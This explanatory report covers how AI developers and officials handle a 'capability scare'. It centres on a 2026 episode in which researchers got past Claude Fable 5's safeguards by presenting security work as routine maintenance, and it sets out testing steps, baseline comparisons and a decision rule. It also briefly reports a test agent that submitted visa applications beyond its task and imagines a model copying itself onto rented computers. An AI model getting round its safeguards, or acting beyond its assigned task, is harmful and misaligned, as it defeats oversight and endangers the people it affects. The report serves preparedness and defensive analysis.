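# What an AI developer must be able to tell officials within an hour of a capability scare

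## What is a capability scare, and why does the first hour matter?

A capability scare occurs when government officials receive a report that an AI model can do something dangerous, or that its safeguards have failed, before anyone has confirmed or refuted it. Some scares are false alarms, some point to a real hazard, and some are a mix of both. Bitcoin plunged in early December 2026 after a week of speculation and official warnings about AI and the encryption that protects the internet (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, *The world is not ending*, 2026). On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI companies, said jointly that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of that encryption while testing unreleased models, and that these posed no immediate threat to the public (Anthropic, 2026).

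In a capability scare, officials have the power to act, but the developer has most of the facts, including the usage logs and test results, as well as the engineers who built the safeguards. The two sides may have very little time to share what they know. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the company had 90 minutes to pull the model, according to a source cited in IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide*. Such short deadlines are the reason for a first-hour brief, a short written and spoken account that the developer gives officials within an hour of learning of the report. The hour is a planning target and has no legal force. California's law, for example, allows 24 hours even for an incident that puts lives at imminent risk, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues note in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency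 Preparedness in China* (2026).

### Terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains and releases the most capable general-purpose AI models. The list of capabilities considered dangerous in these models is fairly settled. The California law covers helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks, and evading the developer's control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models adds harmful manipulation of people. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars of damage.

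A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help. For Fable 5, Anthropic lists training the model to behave safely, limits on who has access, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests. Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some harmless requests that are close to harmful ones, and calls this band the safety margin. So a prompt can get past a classifier and still produce nothing useful to an attacker. An official who hears that a safeguard failed should not assume that the model gave dangerous help.

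A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. It is universal if it works across a wide range of harmful requests, and narrow if it works for only one or a few. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats every model as vulnerable in principle. It recounts that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting work. Because jailbreaks are common, an official learns little from hearing only that somebody has jailbroken a model.

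More depends on the baseline, which is what a person could already do with other available tools, including weaker AI models. The capability gain is how far the reported behaviour takes a person beyond that baseline. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw then, assuming no other tool could, would have given an attacker a new ability. The same behaviour today would provide no gain, because every scanner detects the flaw. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that an advanced cyber capability may later become commonplace defensive practice.

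Comparing a model against a baseline of what other public models can do is sound, but it is also convenient for developers. Each new release by a competitor raises the baseline, which makes any single company's lapse look smaller. Anthropic used this baseline in June in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), arguing that other public models could find the same flaws. An official can accept that argument in principle and still want to see the models tested against each other.

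### How a scare begins

Scares differ chiefly in who holds the evidence when officials first hear of them.

Sometimes the scare starts with the developer's own test result, as it did with the encryption findings. Anthropic and OpenAI reported them to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the details. A developer in this position has the advantage of being able to check its work before it calls anyone, but it also decides when the hour begins. Both companies describe their reports as prompt but are withholding the exact timelines of discovery, so the public cannot judge how prompt they were.

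The developer is in a much weaker position when the report comes from an outsider. A researcher, customer or competitor who finds something may go directly to the government, as Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly did with the Fable 5 finding, according to Nolan (2026). The developer may then learn of the concern from officials who cannot or will not describe it in detail, and spend much of its first hour trying to get the prompts the outsider used.

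A scare can also begin when an AI agent, a model that acts on its own to carry out tasks, does something outside its task. The first case before a new White House task force in October 2026 was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Since the behaviour has already happened in such a case, officials want to know how far it went, whether it is still going on, and sometimes whose agent it is. A November letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026) says banks that find an agent in a customer's account cannot always tell whether it is working for the customer or is rogue.

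Leaks and rumours are the remaining source, and the people spreading them may have no evidence. In late November 2026 rumours spread that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Much encryption relies on the answer being no. According to Caputo and colleagues, Anthropic then announced a theoretical attack on newer, quantum-era encryption, which independent cryptographers judged impractical, and two days later the National Security Agency called for faster encryption upgrades based on private disclosures from AI companies. The companies eventually had to explain that the attack and the disclosed weaknesses were unrelated. A developer facing a rumour like this has to search for something that may not exist, and a flat denial is risky because the rumour could be false while a different,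 real finding sits in a restricted folder.

### Which officials, and what they can do

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) urged the US government to settle which agency would be responsible for what in an AI emergency. Several agencies now have relevant roles. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. The National Security Agency (NSA) handles signals intelligence and defends the most sensitive networks. Under *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register, the NSA's director also uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) protects civilian government networks and can issue binding directives to federal agencies. The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy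 from the White House. The Commerce Department controls exports, and the June order on Fable 5 relied on that power.

Abroad, UK AISI tests models before release but is not a regulator. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act. The Act allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and to fine a provider that refuses.

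The Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force mentioned above, has also existed since October 2026. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it, and it answers to the president and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). One of its members is building a system for developers to give early warning of breaches and jailbreaks, Stan reports, and its leaders have said they will not tolerate "delayed notification". Geller pointed out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) that CISA had no visible place in the task force at its launch. That is odd, given how many of these scares concern computer security.

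Officials who take the call have roughly five options: wait for more evidence, ask the developer for a fix (such as a patch against one jailbreak), restrict access (for instance to users who have proved their identity), have the model withdrawn, or warn others so that likely targets can protect themselves. CNAS argues that the strength of the response should match the assessed risk. American powers to compel developers are patchy, however. The executive order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and in June the government used export controls to restrict an AI model for the first time.

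Warnings have downsides too. On the day the NSA called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, it also said in a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Caputo and colleagues found that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the danger was.

### The two errors and the price of an hour

Officials can go wrong in two ways. A false alarm means acting on a hazard that is not real: customers lose a service, defenders lose a tool, and people take the next warning less seriously. A miss means failing to act on a hazard that is real. Reducing one error usually increases the other, and a simple rule weighs them. Let p be the probability that the hazard is real, H the harm that acting would avert, and C the cost of acting. Officials should act when

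p × H > C, or equivalently when p > C / H.

H counts only the harm the action would prevent, so it depends on the baseline. If attackers can get the same help from another model, closing this one prevents little harm, and the probability needed to justify closure rises.

In a hypothetical case, closing access to a model costs $50 million and, if the hazard is real, averts $2 billion of harm. Closing access is therefore worthwhile if the probability of a real hazard is above 2.5% (50 / 2,000). Officials initially put that probability at 5%, so if they must decide now, they should close access, even though they think it 95% likely that nothing is wrong. Doing nothing would have an expected cost of $100 million (5% of $2 billion), twice the cost of closing access.

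Now suppose that the developer can produce evidence within an hour that will move the probability either down to 0.5% or up to 40%. Weighted by their likelihood, the two results must average to the officials' initial 5%, so the probability rises to 40% about 11.4% of the time (4.5 / 39.5) and falls to 0.5% the other 88.6%. Suppose also that if the hazard is real, the hour's delay adds $100 million of harm to the $2 billion. The expected cost of waiting is then as follows.

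| Source of cost | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Harm during the hour | 5% × $100 million | $5.0 million |
| Probability rises to 40%, officials close access | 11.4% × $50 million | $5.7 million |
| Probability falls to 0.5%, officials leave access open | 88.6% × 0.5% × $2 billion | $8.9 million |
| Total | | $19.6 million |

Waiting an hour for evidence costs about $20 million on average, compared with $50 million for closing access immediately. The evidence is therefore worth about $30 million, nearly all of it because officials usually learn that they can leave the model running. In about one case in 225, however, the hazard is real and officials leave access open anyway, an error that immediate closure would have prevented. An official who expects far more blame for missing a real hazard than for a false alarm may close access even though waiting costs less on average.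 The developer has the opposite bias, because closure would hurt its own revenue and customers, while most of the harm from a real hazard would fall on strangers.

With the other numbers unchanged, waiting becomes the worse choice once the first hour of a real hazard does more than about $710 million of damage. Harm on that scale is more plausible when an agent is already loose in other people's systems, or when a working attack method is public and spreading, than when one researcher has kept a technique confidential. One reason to take fast harm seriously, according to the Senate Commerce Committee letter, is that AI can help attackers exploit software flaws faster than many organisations can respond, and installing a fix across connected systems may take weeks or months.

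Officials also have no reason to wait for weak evidence. If an hour's work could only move the probability to 4% or 8%, they would close access either way, and the delay would add $5 million to the cost. If it could move the probability to 2% or 10%, waiting would cost about $49 million, which saves very little. Evidence is worth waiting for only when at least one possible result would change the decision, and a developer should consider this when choosing which test to run first. That result could also be alarming. If officials had started at 1%, they would have left access open, and the hour would have mattered because it might have given them grounds to close it.

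A middle course is to close access for the hour and then decide. In the example, this is better than waiting with the model open as long as an hour's closure costs less than $5 million, the expected harm it prevents. Developers already take reversible precautions. When Anthropic introduced a stricter tier of protections in May 2025, it said it might turn them off if it determined that a model did not cross the relevant threshold of dangerous capability. But temporary measures tend to last. Fable 5 was still unavailable two weeks after the June order, when CNAS published its analysis, so officials who count only one hour's lost service may badly underestimate the cost of a closure.

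This reasoning assumes that someone can estimate p. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) doubt this in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They argue that AI is hard to predict and that official reviewers concede that likelihood-based assessment fails for this class of risk. But they are writing about long-range planning, where governments rank crises that have not happened. A live scare is easier to assess because there is a particular claim to test, and officials need only judge whether the probability is above or below the threshold. If the threshold is 2.5%, the immediate decision is the same whether the true probability is 5% or 15%.

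The objection still applies when honest estimates range from 0.1% to 20%, as they may well do early in a scare. The rule then gives no clear verdict, and officials fall back on whatever they have arranged beforehand, because an hour is too short to work out a response from scratch. Mengesha and colleagues suggest preparing by working through scenarios, such as an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, and what legal powers could stop it.

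## What happened when officials received a report about Claude Fable 5 in June 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better than any other at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's later account of the episode, Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

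Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 also disclosed, as CNAS notes, that UK AISI had developed a jailbreak of the model's safeguards within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days.

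Relations between Anthropic and the administration were already poor. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over the military use of its models. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that in the spring the administration approved a list of 111 organisations that could use Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration threatened export controls over such a case a couple of weeks before the June order, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without any threat. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched.

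### The Amazon report

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards. They presented security work on flawed code as routine maintenance, and the model did work that it had refused when they asked for it openly. Anthropic later gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a member of a Commerce Department advisory committee. Moussouris explains in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the flaws in the code were already public or had been planted by the researchers, and that the researchers needed several manual steps to turn the model's output into scripts for testing the repairs.

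In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Security teams call this a proof of concept and use it to confirm that a flaw is real. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, acknowledged in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that an attacker can also use it as a blueprint.

Accounts differ on how the report reached the government. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon say that the company promptly told Anthropic, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the matter on Thursday, June 11, during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a source who said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon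 has declined to discuss the details.

Axios reported that at least five other companies called officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Their calls were strong evidence of a wider failure if each company had found its own way past the safeguards, but added little if they were passing on Amazon's finding. Anthropic believed on Friday that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

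### The calls of Friday, June 12

Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other senior officials met that morning, then tried to reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Most of what the public knows about the next few hours comes from anonymous sources with a stake in the dispute.

According to the officials, Anthropic claimed that Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached, and the company brushed off their concerns. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's initial position was that this was "not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. Nolan reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model and that Amodei had refused. A senior White House official called the export controls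 a last resort after hours of "begging" the company to cooperate.

Anthropic's spokesperson called the story about the retreat "absolutely false". In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, sources close to the company said that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. They said that the first call included no details of the threat, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to Anthropic said that officials first asked for Amodei at around noon, that he was on the phone within an hour and 15 minutes, and that the company offered other senior leaders in the meantime.

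Much of what the two sides say is compatible. Other executives could have responded by 12:15pm and Amodei by 1:15pm. An Anthropic source told Axios that the call with the 90-minute deadline came at 1pm, so the deadline expired at 2:30pm. The government's order did not arrive until 5:21pm, so officials apparently let their own deadline pass by almost three hours, which fits their claim that they spent hours trying to persuade the company. The remaining contradiction, which only call records could settle, is over when the talks began. An official said they began early on Friday, whereas Anthropic's sources put the first contact around midday.

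Even by the company's own account of the timing, its chief executive may have taken more than an hour to come to the phone. Offering other leaders was sensible, but it would have helped only if officials believed those leaders had the authority to withdraw the model.

The two sides disagree less about what Amodei said on the calls. He joined three, with roughly half a dozen senior officials, and argued that the bypass was specific and did not carry the risk of a universal jailbreak. Company officials also said that people could do the same thing with other models. According to Cai and Haslett, Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to withdrawing Fable 5, and Bessent told him that he was making a "bad decision".

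Cairncross and Bessent were unmoved, partly because the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings and officials felt that they had "proof". The NSA could confirm that the bypass worked, and Anthropic did not seriously dispute that. But a working bypass does not necessarily give an attacker anything new, and none of the officials whom Cai and Haslett quote mentioned comparing Fable 5 with other models. In the rule p × H > C, officials took the working bypass as settling p, the probability of a real hazard. Amodei was arguing about H, the harm that withdrawal would avert, which depends on what attackers could already do with other models. Because they were addressing different questions, the two sides could talk for hours without answering each other.

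### The shutdown and the way back

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern. It barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. The directive gave no specific account of the security concern, and Anthropic said that evening that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. Anthropic believed the order was based on a report it had reviewed, but it was still partly guessing at what it had to rebut.

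Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. By about 10pm, users had lost both models.

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, and met researchers from CAISI at the Commerce Department. The talks ended on Monday with the controls still in place. Officials continued to believe that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and so reach the stronger cyber capabilities of Mythos, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026).

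The government first eased the controls on June 26, when it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. Lutnick's letter tied the decision to Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic does not keep them.

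### What later testing found

On June 30, Anthropic published its fullest results from testing whether other models could match what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Many less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tested also reproduced the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's small, cheap models.

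Anthropic chose the models, ran the tests and published the results without success rates. The results are still believable because Amazon had the same material and OpenAI's model was on public sale, so a false claim would have been easy to expose. A more serious limitation is that the test was very easy. Every model passed, even the smallest, so the test could not separate strong models from weak ones. It shows that the behaviour in the report involved no capability gain, but not what the same technique might have drawn out of Fable 5 on harder code, where the underlying model is far ahead of Haiku 4.5.

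On that wider point, Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos and that the reported behaviour fell within its classifiers' safety margin. Two outsiders broadly agree. Moussouris called the behaviour ordinary defensive work and denied that it was a bypass. That is a stronger claim than Anthropic's, since the model had refused the open request. Stamos, who had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute, said that only the Mythos models could turn proofs of concept into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise.

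Stamos also organised an open letter to Lutnick and Cairncross, dated June 14, asking them to lift the order. It had more than 40 signatories that evening and nearly 150 two days later, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. They included security executives and researchers at Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and weaponising flaws but "not uniquely good", that GPT-5.5 and Kimi could replicate the behaviour, and that the order took the best tools away from defenders. The letter is useful evidence about what security professionals can already do with other models, but weaker evidence about Amazon's report because, as Moussouris acknowledged, her fellow signatories had not read the report.

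The government's own testers might have resolved the matter. Anthropic reports that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, government experts ended up with a high opinion of the same safeguards whose failure had prompted the order. But the summary is Anthropic's, and it covers the safeguards as a whole, which could be strong overall and still have a specific weakness. On June 26 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to Cairncross and the White House science director about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test findings, which may be why Anthropic, rather than CAISI, announced the result.

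Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. In June, Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defenders. She was wrong that the technique would resist a fix, but the fix did weaken the model for defenders, as she predicted.

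### A false alarm or reasonable caution?

Based on these results, the scare looks like a false alarm. The obvious check was to give the same code to another public model and compare the output. There was time to do this, because about a day passed between Jassy's conversation with Bessent and the directive. Anthropic may have had even more time, if Amazon told it as promptly as Amazon's sources say.

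Anthropic did make the comparison that day. Its statement that Friday evening named GPT-5.5 as a model with the same level of capability, and its executives had made the same argument by phone. By then, according to Axios, officials had already told the company that they would impose controls. The comparison also came from the party with the most to lose, and the government had no standing process for repeating it. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to provide one. A quick baseline comparison could therefore have exposed the false alarm only if someone whom officials trusted had run it or watched Anthropic run it.

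Some officials might have remained worried even then. One told Axios that the government did not regard other models on the market as national security threats, because they fell below the level set by Mythos. On this view, the danger lies in what the safeguards block, so a bypass that has released only routine material still warns that a later one could release something dangerous. That position is coherent but too broad. Every safeguard has some bypass, so the same reasoning would be an argument against releasing any model built on Mythos, yet the government had let Fable 5 launch three days earlier.

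Another reason for caution is that the report came from Amazon, which stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered and so had little reason to exaggerate. The NSA had also examined the findings. Amodei had compared the dangers of Anthropic's technology to a nuclear bomb, according to the senior White House official, and officials were baffled when he would not take the system down.

Officials also had direct experience of Mythos. On the day Jassy spoke to Bessent, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, told a Senate hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, a later Associated Press report, gives an official's milder account. Mythos had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours in a test exercise with intelligence agencies,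 but this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. Even the milder account would make an official nervous about a public model built on the same foundations.

But the exercise is evidence of what Mythos could do, which nobody disputed. It raises the estimate of the harm if Fable 5's safeguards had failed completely, but it is not evidence about whether they did. Administration officials seem to have believed the failure was much more serious than the report showed. They told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, and Stamos both describe something far more limited. If the officials believed what they told Fox Business, that was the most important error of the day, and someone with the report could have corrected it in a few minutes.

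The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a source who said that the White House acted partly on suspicions that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says that officials never raised this in the calls. Such suspicions would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5, whose users already had a version with fewer safeguards and didn't need a jailbreak. CyberScoop reported that Warner suspected hostility towards the company and asked whether "objective national security concerns or something else" lay behind the order. A developer cannot rebut a concern that officials haven't raised, so even a perfect answer about the jailbreak might not have satisfied them.

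On balance, officials had good reason to demand urgent answers, and probably to ask for a short pause while they got them. They had much weaker grounds for an open-ended order that kept Fable 5 from the public for more than two weeks. Anthropic seems to have been right about the finding, but no published account describes it offering a temporary restriction while the two sides checked. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that a fix or a pause would have prevented the order. That is doubtful, because the NSA had wanted controls since before the launch, but a pause of a few hours would have been far less disruptive than the order.

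The table lists what officials needed to know. Its last column gives a judgement of how long each check takes, assuming Anthropic already had Amazon's report when the hour began.

| Question | When an answer became public | Answerable within an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the bypass work? | June 12, when Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration | Yes, by repeating the prompts |
| What did the model produce? | June 12 in outline; June 14 from Moussouris; the exploit demonstration on June 30 | Yes, by reading the report |
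| Can other public models do the same? | June 12 for finding the flaws; June 30 for the exploit demonstration | Yes, for two or three models |
| Does the technique unlock Mythos's stronger capabilities? | June 12, when Anthropic said it did not; repeated on June 30, both times without detailed results | In part: a few harder tasks would give a first indication |
| Has anyone used it to do harm? | No public answer; the suspicion about a China-linked group remains unresolved | In part: a first search of usage logs |
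| Can Anthropic cut off foreign users alone? | June 12: no | Yes, at once |
| Can Anthropic block the technique, and at what cost? | June 30: yes, with more false alarms for ordinary users | No, though it could have offered a temporary restriction |
| Do government testers trust the safeguards? | June 30, only through Anthropic | No, unless CAISI had results ready from before the launch |

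## What evidence can tell a real hazard from a false alarm within an hour?

A developer that has received a report like Amazon's can learn a good deal in an hour if it runs the right tests in a sensible order. An invented example, which later sections also use, shows roughly how much. At 14:00 an outside firm tells a developer that its newly released model writes working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) after a jailbreak, and attaches the prompts it used. The developer wants test results by 14:50 so that it has ten minutes to prepare what it will tell officials.

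The timetable below is an estimate. It assumes that the team already has test machines, accounts with rival companies and a tool for searching its logs, and that different people run several checks at once.

| Check | Question | Starts | First answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve logs, record the model version | What exactly are we testing? | 14:00 | 14:05 |
| Reproduce the behaviour | Does it happen, and how often? | 14:05 | 14:15 |
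| Run the output | Do the exploits work? | 14:10 | 14:50 |
| Try weaker and rival models | Could people do this already? | 14:15 | 14:50 |
| Vary the task | How far does the technique reach? | 14:15 | 14:50 |
| Search usage logs | Is anyone else doing it? | 14:15 | 14:50 |
| Review access controls | What can we switch off, and for whom? | 14:00 | 14:20 |

### Preserving the evidence and repeating the behaviour

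Delay in saving the logs can destroy evidence, although saving them doesn't show whether the hazard is real. Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from models such as Fable 5 for at least 30 days, then deletes them automatically unless they fall under a safety investigation or the law requires the company to keep them. Opening an investigation immediately preserves records that might otherwise be deleted that night.

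Testers need to record which model answered each prompt as well as which one they selected. When Fable 5's classifiers flagged a prompt in Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. The coding tool Claude Code noted the switch only in a separate log entry, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Testers who sent prompts through the API, the interface for other companies' software, got a refusal unless they had turned on the fallback. On one set of graduate-level science questions, the testing firm Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93% when Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts and at 56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

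A team that replays the outside firm's prompts through the wrong route may see harmless answers from a weaker model and conclude that the report is false. The team also needs to record which classifier settings were active, because a developer can retune them at any time and the firm may have tested an earlier version.

Sometimes this check alone can rule out part of a scare. Shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of an alleged jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic examined the examples and told the trade press that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. If true, that is a strong rebuttal, but readers had only Anthropic's word for it.

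Next, the team sends the firm's exact prompts many times to the public version of the model, with its safeguards on. A model's output is partly random, so a prompt that succeeds once may fail on the next try. If a jailbreak works one time in ten, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time. A few failures therefore don't refute a report, especially when the team has only a second-hand description of the prompts. A success proves that the bypass is real, and the government seems to have stopped checking at roughly that point in June.

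Code that looks like an exploit may not work. To check, the team runs it against a copy of the vulnerable program on an isolated machine and counts it as successful only if it does something unambiguous, such as reading a secret file the team planted. The team then runs the same code against a repaired copy, where it should fail. If it succeeds against both, the test is measuring something other than the flaw.

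Running the code is also safer than asking another AI model to judge it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites research finding that automated graders tend to favour models from their own family.

By 14:50 in the example, the exploits have worked on 12 of 20 test targets, or 60%. The 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so a true success rate outside that range would fit the result poorly. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for whether the 20 targets resemble the software that attackers care about. If the team took the targets from old public exercises, the model may have seen the solutions in training, in which case 60% would overstate what it can do against unfamiliar code.

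Eight failures in 20 are little reassurance when the outputs are exploits, because an attacker can usually find out which ones work by running them. A failure does little to hinder the attacker unless it alerts the victim. Unreliable output does matter in some cases. Anthropic argues that a jailbreak gives an attacker less if it takes an expert to pick out the outputs that work.

### Comparing models and varying the task

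The team gives the same 20 targets to weaker models and to publicly available rival models. In the example, a public rival succeeds on 11 without a jailbreak, or 55%, with a confidence interval of about 34% to 74%.

The team found no sign of a large capability gain on this kind of target, which is useful to an official deciding whether to withdraw the model. But this result does not show that the two models are equally capable. The observed gap is five percentage points, but if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples, the new model's true success rate could be anything from about 24 points below the rival's to 33 points above it. The team would need roughly 1,500 targets per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point gap.

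Models with similar totals can also have different abilities. If the new model broke 12 of 20 targets and its rival broke 11 of the same 20, they must have at least three successes in common, but the new model could have broken as many as nine that the rival did not. The new model would be a real gain for an attacker who wanted one of those nine in particular. Comparing the two lists takes a minute, and the team may learn more from it than from the percentages.

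The comparison is fair only if both models had the same tools, time and number of attempts. Engineers who know their own model well and use the rival carelessly will exaggerate the gain, while a company that wants a reassuring result has a motive to understate it. The targets also need to be moderately difficult. The exploit demonstration in Amazon's report was too easy to show a difference between the models, but in this comparison each model fails on some targets.

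The behaviour could still cause harm even if a rival model is also capable of it, since attackers could use either model. Officials might reasonably keep access to the new model open and still warn defenders about both.

The team measures breadth by testing the model on other kinds of flaw, other programming languages and better-defended software. It should also test the stages of an attack separately, because finding a flaw and writing an exploit for it are different abilities. In the example, the jailbroken model fails on all 20 targets from a harder class.

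Twenty straight failures are compatible with any true success rate up to about 14%. At 14%, the team would still see that result about one time in twenty, and at 2% it would see it two times in three. Low rates can matter because attackers choose how often to try. Someone with a 5% chance against each of 50 systems has a 92% chance of breaking into at least one. The team would need about 60 straight failures to push the upper limit below 5%.

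A score of zero may also mean that the test does not work. The team can check by having a human expert, or a version of the model without safeguards, attempt the same targets. If the version without safeguards breaks five of the 20 targets and the jailbroken model breaks none, the dangerous ability exists but this jailbreak has not unlocked it. If neither breaks any, the model may lack the ability, or the team may have prompted it badly.

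### Searching the logs and narrowing access

Tests show only what a model can do, so the team also searches usage logs to see what people have done with it. They look for prompts that resemble the reported technique and for accounts that received working exploits. In the example, the search covers 70% of traffic and finds three accounts with the same pattern.

Some, all or none of the three accounts may belong to attackers. One could belong to the firm that made the report, another to the developer's own testers, and the third to a security company doing legitimate work. The team can start telling them apart within minutes by reading the conversations and checking who pays for the accounts. If any of the three is attacking somebody's systems, that matters more than all of the test scores, and the developer should cut off that account before finishing the other checks.

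The missing 30% may well differ from the rest, because the traffic that a developer cannot search often belongs to large companies with strict privacy terms. The team therefore cannot assume that it contains just one or two more accounts, as the searched traffic would suggest. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a scheme, due to begin in phases from autumn 2026, that lets such customers store monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Automated systems still look for misuse, but they send their warnings to the customer's staff, with no human review by Anthropic. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that OpenAI has announced a system that monitors for safety without keeping prompts or outputs. These arrangements protect confidential data, but in a scare the developer may have to telephone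 its customers to find out what happened, and some of them will not answer within the hour.

Finding no matches in the conversations a developer can search is weak evidence that nobody has used the technique. Anthropic notes that sophisticated misuse may be spread over many sessions and accounts, so that no single conversation looks suspicious. A narrow search also misses anyone who has reworded the jailbreak, and broadening it brings in ordinary programmers.

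Meanwhile, other engineers work out what the developer can restrict or shut off. It may be able to suspend the three accounts, block the reported prompts, make the classifiers stricter, restrict the model to verified users or withdraw it. Some of the narrower options may not be available, as Anthropic found in June when it could not single out foreign users.

Engineers can be too optimistic about such controls if they have never used them. Blocking the firm's exact prompts may stop the demonstration but leave the technique working, so the team should try a few rewordings before it says the problem is under control. It should also confirm that the block works on every platform where the model runs. Fable 5, for example, runs on the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as on Anthropic's own. Making classifiers stricter is quick but blocks more harmless work, and a more precise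 fix takes longer. Anthropic spent about two weeks on the classifier that blocked Amazon's technique.

### What makes a result interpretable

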